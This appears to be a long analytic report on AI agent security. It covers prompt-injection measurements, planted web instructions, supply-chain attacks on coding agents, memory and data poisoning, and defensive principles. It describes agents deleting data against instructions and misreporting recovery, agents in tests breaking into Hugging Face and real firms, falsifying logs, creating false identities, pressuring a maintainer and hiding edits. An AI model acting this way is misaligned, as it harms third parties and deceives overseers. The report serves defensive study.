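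The definition of success also varies. In the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the planted task and also finished the user's task. In their automated attacks, carrying out the planted task was enough. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks, and the score covers only connectors to outside services. Subtracting it from 100% would not give a figure comparable with the success rate of an adaptive attack on a browser.

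The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what an attacker could try, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. But they were a fixed set that Anthropic had also used for earlier models, so that limit may not hold for new scenarios.

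OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of work. But the trading firm needs to know whether a stranger's letter can get an assistant to send an invoice to the wrong address, which may not break any safety rule. The firm could find out by testing its own assistant, with its real permissions and filters, against attackers who can write as many letters as they like.

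## Attacks found outside the laboratory

Security researchers have found hostile text aimed at AI systems on web pages, in links and in software packages. Finding such text may not mean much, because it may never have reached an AI system in use, or may have reached one and caused no harm.

### Instructions planted on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and then checked the matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) from only 285 hosts.

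Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The table sorts them by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
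| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were requests for nonsense, such as a string of random numbers, but 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database table. Website operators had planted 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites, so much of this text looks like an attempt to keep AI crawlers away or spoil the data they collect.

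The count is a lower limit. The search could miss instructions in other languages or in disguised wording, and it could not detect hostile text that was behind a login or shown only to AI agents. A data thief has more reason to hide instructions than a website owner playing a prank, so the search probably missed a larger share of data theft attempts than of pranks.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked at older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, and the researchers concluded that planted instructions last a long time. Their method misses any instruction removed before October 2025, however. They also found that 34% of the instructions in the pages' ordinary HTML elements had gone by January 2026. Instructions elsewhere, such as in the headers a server sends with a page, may last longer.

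Researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the planted instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read pages as plain text, which removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers. Some of the apparent resistance came from 654 runs that ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six runs the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would carry out a planted command.

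### Google's search

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for phrases typical of instructions to AI systems, used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged in its document, and then had people review the findings. Google found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to deter AI agents and some harmless guidance for AI summaries. A small number of instructions were designed to steal data, and others told an agent to delete the files on its user's computer.

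Google judged the malicious attempts unsophisticated. Its example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment, and it saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts at data theft, which is consistent with Google's assessment. However, the two searches used the same archive and similar phrases, so they could have missed the same attacks.

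Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, without giving the counts. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 cases to 33, the increase could easily be chance. Editions of Common Crawl also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated. It bases this forecast less on the 32% increase than on its reasoning that agents are becoming more valuable targets and that attackers can use agents of their own to cut costs.

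### Pages that ask an agent for money

Security companies have described more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes an advertisement for supposed military glasses. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the ad that the ad had already passed review. Unit 42 presents this as the first real bypass of an AI ad reviewer, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer in use.

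Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns. In one, a website posing as software documentation contained hidden instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, either by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed address. The site showed human visitors the same payment options. In the other, a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for models to rank the copy above the real site.

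Zscaler did not identify any agent that had paid. The cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects the payments came from earlier scams. To test whether agents would pay, the company built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four of the models made the payment. In the DeBank test, two models accepted the fake site under different conditions, but none did when the agent could compare it with the real site.

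Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although they came from its own sandbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report, makes clear that the results came from a sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says instead that the campaigns made agents send unauthorised payments and caused financial losses. Anyone counting incidents from that database would include losses that Zscaler never reported.

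### Tools for sale

Some criminals apparently expect others to pay for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that adds hidden instructions to emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations would matter to the trading firm because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts them, so an AI assistant could read one that no employee had opened.

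The advertisements show that someone is offering the tools, not that they work or that anyone has used them successfully. Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs as the seller intended. It also suggests that criminals have been slow to switch to these techniques because deceiving people still works well. Cybersecurity Dive reported on the tools in August 2026, and *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also describes them, but both rely on Proofpoint, so neither adds independent evidence.

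Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Proofpoint sell security products and benefit when customers worry about prompt injection. That is no reason to think they invented the pages or the advertisements, and Zscaler published the web addresses it found. A confirmed theft would have drawn more attention than a sandbox test, so a company that knew of one would probably have reported it.

### Attacks through coding tools

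Attackers have had more success with coding tools, partly because programmers install new versions from public sources and give the tools broad access to their computers.

In July 2025 an attacker inserted instructions to wipe users' computers into the Amazon Q Developer extension, which puts an AI assistant inside a popular code editor. Amazon then released the altered version to users, as 404 Media first reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, traced the attack to an access token with too many permissions in the system that builds the extension (*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, 2025). The token let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included that code in version 1.84.0.

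*Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) reports that the extension had nearly a million installations, but that figure does not show how many people received the bad version. AWS says the malicious code had a syntax error and never ran, so it reached customers' computers without causing damage. Kevin McLaughlin of The Information reports that AWS also said no customers lost data. SC Media quotes the attacker's claim to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Whether or not the error was deliberate, Amazon's checks before release did not stop the code.

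The attack on Nx, a tool for building software, did cause harm. It began in August 2025 with an unsafe script. An attacker could put a command in the title of a proposed code change and the script would run it, much as a visitor to the web shop could put a database command in the name field. The Nx team withdrew the script a day after introducing it, but the attacker still exploited the flaw and stole the token Nx used to publish its packages.

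With that token, the attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm, a public registry of software packages. They stayed there for four hours according to the Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), or just over five according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025). The malware searched programmers' computers for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

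The security company Wiz, cited by BeyondMachines, found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files in the leaked material. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post and a weaker source, puts the total at 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 affected repositories. Attackers later used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

The malware also prompted any copies of the AI tools Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q it found on the computer to search for sensitive files, according to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. A blog post also titled *s1ngularity* says the malware started these tools with their permission checks switched off, and that some refused the request while many complied.

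It is hard to tell how much the AI tools added to the damage, because the malware already had the victim's access and also collected files itself. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not have helped, because the malware sent its request the way a user would rather than through outside text.

The attacker who compromised Cline, another coding agent, seems to have got in through an AI system. Cline used a language model to sort the problem reports that strangers posted on GitHub. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that the title of a report could make the model run commands, and that an attacker could use this to obtain the token for publishing Cline's software. Khan says that someone else found his test and used it against Cline. Later that month the attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, and programmers reportedly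 downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours.

The unauthorised version of Cline installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that users had not asked for, so the known harm was small compared with that from the Nx attack. But the attacker could have installed something worse. Conventional weaknesses also contributed. The sorting and release systems shared stored build files, and Cline failed to revoke the right token after Khan's disclosure. A properly isolated release system would have limited a successful injection to the sorting of problem reports.

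### Tay

The best-known case of strangers corrupting a chatbot is much older than these tools. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations with young people on Twitter. Users sent it hostile text that got it to publicly post racist and otherwise abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Some of the worst messages from Microsoft's chatbot Tay were repetitions of what users had told it to repeat. Tay is still often cited as an example of data poisoning. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain how many of the other messages came from what Tay had learned. The case shows why a company should not let strangers influence a public chatbot without checks. It is weak evidence about whether someone could poison a modern model, because developers normally train these models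 before release rather than during each conversation.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from its training data or from a page it found while preparing the answer. If the claim came from the training data, it has affected the model's parameters, and the developer may have to train the model further to remove it. If it came from a web page, the chatbot may stop repeating it as soon as the search leaves that page out.

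The best-known disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Some researchers suspected that the network existed mainly to influence AI models, because its sites attracted few human readers.

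Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited a Pravda site in 8%, mostly on topics that better sources had hardly covered. The rates differ partly because NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests from a user who wanted to spread the claim.

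In both studies, some answers linked to Pravda sites, which suggests that the chatbots found the pages through web search. Neither study shows that propaganda changed what a model learned in training. To test that, researchers would need to switch off web search and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

### Preferences planted in memory

Some assistants also keep a memory of notes about the user that the software can add to the context window in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant advertising in these notes. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or sent similar links by email. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

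Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals. Free software made the buttons easy to create. A planted preference could matter most when someone who has forgotten clicking the button asks for medical or financial advice weeks later.

Microsoft collected the links from email traffic and did not count how many people had clicked them or how many assistants' memories had changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its examples of a ruined business and a child harmed by a game are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells an assistant and security software, though its finding is partly about a weakness in its own kind of product.

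As with Nx, the request reaches the model as if the user had typed it, so a defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would not catch it. However, this kind of poisoning is much easier to undo than the poisoning of training data. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, users can read their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

### Backdoors from pretraining

None of these cases involves a confirmed malicious backdoor planted in a deployed model through its pretraining data. That is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because none of these investigations looked for one. To confirm a backdoor, a developer that found suspicious behaviour would have to trace it to particular documents and show that someone wrote them to cause it.

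The searches of Common Crawl would probably not have found the poison either. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough, which would be one page in 10 million in an edition of 2.5 billion pages. That is about 80 times rarer than the pages with planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, and poisoned documents do not have to contain any of the phrases used in those searches.

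## Agents that exceeded their task with no attacker involved

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with its training data or hidden anything in the text it reads. Suppose an employee at the trading firm asks the email assistant to free up space in a full mailbox, and the assistant deletes five years of contracts. The assistant had permission to delete mail, the employee was entitled to ask, and no outsider gained anything. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing, but permission limits and sandboxes could still have helped.

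Accounts of such cases often fail to distinguish the model's unrequested tool call from the ordinary security weakness that let it take effect, such as a password that gave too much access or a network connection that someone should have closed. When investigators write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are usually summarising the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. That reasoning is useful evidence but may not fully explain the action.

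### Deletions during ordinary work

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

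The model chose to run the destructive command against an explicit instruction, but that instruction was only text in its context window, and no software enforced it. The agent also had access to the live database while developing the application. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, a standard precaution unrelated to AI. Lemkin published the agent's explanation that it had panicked, but models generate such explanations the same way they generate any other text, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

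The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the interruption affected one cost-reporting tool in one region. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

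These accounts are compatible. The access controls were too loose, which explains why a deletion was possible but not who or what decided on it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but one outage isn't enough to show whether a person would have made it as often as an agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are better documented, and most of them happened during tests. In July OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden code called a flag. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block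 dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

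According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to Sol, so size doesn't explain the difference.

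OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the flags. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to also check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

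METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may still be right that the agents meant no damage, even though they knew they were taking part in an attack.

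The 700 agents did not all decide independently to join the attack. One agent found working passwords and posted them for the rest, and hundreds switched to the attack after another agent posted a method that worked. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The 700 were at most about 3.5% of all the agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the others may never have seen the messages.

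### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's timeline begins on 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that depended on files it could not reach and tried to get around the network block. It failed, but other agents succeeded on 26 May, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop the test.

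On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service from which they installed software. It took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

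The faults that let the agents through were mostly familiar. Many test runs shared the same password for the installation service, which had flaws its maker didn't know about. Hugging Face users had left working passwords where anyone could find them, and Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses too. A human intruder could have used all of them. OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then, agents had also obtained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's own servers.

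Training may have contributed. OpenAI says the research model was being trained during the weeks when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet. If doing so earned them better scores, training would have reinforced the behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and says a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR did not examine that question during its own six days at OpenAI.

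METR's findings have other limits. Its investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents to read much of the material, though they say these agents are often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents being investigated had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications that METR found were small tests, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. But METR can't rule out that it missed more elaborate falsifications.

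### Claude and three real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had made contact with two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

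The main conventional fault was that the test machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. In these runs, Claude was asked to break into a fictional company's machines and find a flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

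In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and found a real company whose website had the same name. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be “NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution”. It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was not real, partly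 because the systems gave the year as 2026.

The third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable for the third model, which had received false information and stopped once it worked out the truth, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic also observes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The models faced different situations, so the difference in behaviour may have little to do with their age.

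A similar incident with another developer's models supports the emphasis on the test environment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models in an Irregular test also had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This breached confidentiality, whatever the agent was trying to do. A conventional security fault must also have been involved, since either the portal's access checks let the agent in or the agent held access it should not have had.

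### An internet connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet during its tests. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The institute (AISI) ran seven models on two such networks, for 122 runs in total, and the unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of them. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, which block hacking attempts.

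In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also planted instructions where other people's AI tools might read and follow them, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

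Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run out of 35. The remaining five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

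It is debatable how clearly the agents were told their limits. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within those limits. Impossible tasks were a factor at OpenAI too. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

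Willison wrote in August that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", whereas AISI wrote that its agents took unsanctioned action. Both descriptions are fair. AISI chose to open the internet connection and had no person or software watching specifically for such behaviour during the runs. A general security alarm about unusual traffic revealed what the agent was doing. But nobody at AISI chose to invent false identities. AISI has since promised narrower internet access and live monitoring, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

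### The same temptation in simulation

In September AISI used simulations to test how often models carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people install. It reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. With the cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

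By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that, in its own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls when browsing the web or doing office work.

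The wording of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. Socket also reports AISI simulations from the document that accompanied Astra's release. Astra attempted an attack in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt did not mention how the agent could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt forbade it. A model that mostly respects stated limits but assumes that anything not forbidden is allowed could do well in a test with a clearly authorised target and badly in one without. This is a guess, since the tests also differed in other ways.

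The thirtyfold drop is a good reason for the trading firm to write down what its assistant must not do. The written rule isn't enough on its own, because agents still ignored the prohibition in two of 500 runs, and Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite a prohibition.

A model may act differently when it believes its surroundings are artificial, as Mythos 5 did when it published the package. This weakens the evidence from simulations and, to some extent, from live incidents. AISI says it cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If a model behaves recklessly only because it thinks nothing is real, a simulation will exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. But the Anthropic cases show that a model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real.

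### How often agents exceed their task

The table lists the cases with a known number of runs or tasks. Unless noted, the models had fewer safeguards than commercially available ones.

| Setting | Runs or tasks | With an unauthorised or seriously flagged action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of past tests | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, live internet, seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
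| AISI simulation, Astra, prompt silent on internet use | 499 | 60 | 12.0% |
| AISI simulation, Astra, internet use forbidden | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| OpenAI simulation of its internal coding work, Sol (safeguards may differ) | 54,218 | 73 | 0.13% |
| OpenAI simulation of its internal coding work, Astra (safeguards may differ) | 54,218 | 34 | 0.06% |

The highest share is almost 3,000 times the lowest, mainly because the rows count different things. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. Its total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Claude may never have tried in most of them. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, in a test that gave every agent a connection and a reason to look for a way around the task.

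The last two rows come closest to everyday work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given to Codex and counted the actions its monitoring flagged as serious. At Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks, a company that gave an agent 1,000 tasks a day would see roughly four flags a week. Flagged actions may not cause harm, and tasks at an AI company may differ from those at a trading firm. OpenAI also developed both models, and no outside group has repeated the result.

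The table omits the two cases from ordinary deployments because nobody has published how many tasks the Replit and Amazon agents completed without trouble. A loss like that of Lemkin's database would be much more alarming if it happened once in a thousand sessions than once in ten million. The number of failures is also unknown, since an agent's deletion of a folder will probably never make the news if the user quickly restores it from a backup.

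Rates under normal safeguards are also missing. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. OpenAI built a new test after the Hugging Face break-in and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT normally uses. OpenAI gave only the ratio, so the remaining rate is unknown. A hundredfold drop from 10% would leave one run in 1,000, while the same drop from 0.1% would leave one in 100,000.

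## Expert judgement: how much of this is new

Any security engineer would recognise many of the faults behind these incidents, such as shared passwords and loose permissions. Specialists differ on how new the remaining problems are. Some stress that language models have a weakness nobody knows how to remove. Others stress that engineers have spent decades building safe systems from parts they don't trust.

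### An inherently confusable deputy

In a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, technical director David C warned security staff against treating the two attacks as the same problem. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A database executes commands and stores or uses data, and parameterised queries keep the two separate. A model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detectors, special training and markers around outside text are all attempts to add one, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

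David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could have repaired Hardy's compiler by making users hand over a ticket for each file, but David C argues that nobody can repair a language model's confusion this way, so developers should expect it and reduce its likelihood and effects. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

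The argument about next tokens explains why developers have no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks must succeed. For example, SecPO's training made one adaptive attack succeed far less often without changing how the model reads text. The wording "may never" also does not rule out a different kind of model.

### The NCSC's advice at the trading firm

David C aligns his advice with TS 104 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. He recommends four steps:

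- **Awareness.** Developers and the managers responsible for the risk should know that no product removes it.
- **Secure design.** Ordinary software should restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces.
- **Making attacks harder.** Marking outside text helps, but attackers can reword their way around any list of forbidden phrases. Buyers should distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.
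- **Monitoring.** Logs should cover tool calls and possibly everything the model reads and writes, because failed calls can reveal an attacker who is still practising.

For the design step, he quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. At the trading firm, a customer's letter would leave the assistant able to send that customer's own contract but not other customers' invoices. The rule becomes a burden when the assistant reads many letters together. To be safe, it should then have only the privileges that all the senders share:

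$$\text{privileges} = \bigcap_i \text{privileges}(\text{sender}_i)$$

After reading letters from twenty suppliers, the assistant could do almost nothing. The firm also has to know who really wrote each letter, since a letter with a forged sender address would get the customer's privileges.

Monitoring can also miss attacks. Half of the successful attacks on SecPO took about 96 or more attempts, which would give the firm dozens of strange letters to notice. But a model that ignores a planted instruction makes no failed call, so the firm would have to examine the letters themselves. An attacker who can buy the same assistant could also practise on that copy and send the firm only the letter that works.

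### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several universities, starts from the same weakness but relies more on older work. Operating systems routinely run untrusted programs. When such a program requests a file, a component called a reference monitor first checks the request against a policy. The researchers want agents to treat the model the same way, letting it request any action but not authorise one. The protection should then hold whether an attacker has manipulated the model, a backdoor has taken effect or the model has made a mistake.

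The paper sets out four principles besides least privilege. The trusted part of the system must resist tampering, the monitor must check every request ("complete mediation"), the system must control where information goes after someone has obtained it, and the design must allow for human error.

The researchers used these principles to analyse eleven attacks on real products. In one, hidden text in a code file could make Claude Code read stored keys and put them into the address of a network test command. Looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked the user's permission for many commands that could send data out, but not for this one. The researchers count this as a failure of least privilege and of information flow.

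In their table, all eleven attacks broke the information-flow principle and six broke least privilege. The old principles therefore describe the new attacks, but this is weak evidence that the old remedies would have stopped them, because almost any data theft counts as a forbidden information flow once it has happened. A proper test would rebuild the products with the remedies in place and measure both the attacks and the lost work, as the developers of CaMeL and FIDES did on a benchmark. Earlence Fernandes worked on both this paper and the earlier one by Christodorescu and colleagues, which also collected eleven attacks, so the two are not independent.

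The paper has a better argument about how defences improve. If an engineer removes actions from the set a policy allows, and enforcement keeps working, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model gives no such assurance. In He and colleagues' experiment, a larger collection of training attacks was associated with a weaker defence.

### Where the old principles run out

The researchers say that one of three problems in applying these principles to agents is separating instructions from data in the context window. Even with perfect separation, an agent that finds instructions, for example in a tool's documentation, would need a way to decide which to follow. Agents have no equivalent of the precise rules that determine which code may run next in a conventional system.

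Another problem is writing the policy. A reference monitor needs exact rules, whereas an employee gives the assistant a task in ordinary language. If *N* is what the employee meant and *P* is the formal policy, the two should agree about every action *a* in every situation *s* the system can reach:

$$\text{allowed}_P(a,s) = \text{allowed}_N(a,s)$$

Nobody can check this completely, because *N* is ambiguous. If the employee says to send nothing sensitive outside the firm, someone still has to decide whether the price list is sensitive and whether a freelance accountant counts as outside it. A second language model could write the policy, but then the firm's security would again depend on a model that an attacker might fool.

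The remaining problem is tracking information through the model. As with FIDES, software can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model has read, so the labels soon become useless. The researchers suggest measuring how much each source affected an output, for instance by removing one letter and seeing whether the tool call changes. This would allow more useful work, but the measurement would be an estimate, so a policy based on it would lose some of the certainty that makes the approach attractive. All eleven attacks broke the information-flow principle, so they share a remedy, but researchers have not finished developing it.

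### Whether ordinary software can hold a capable agent

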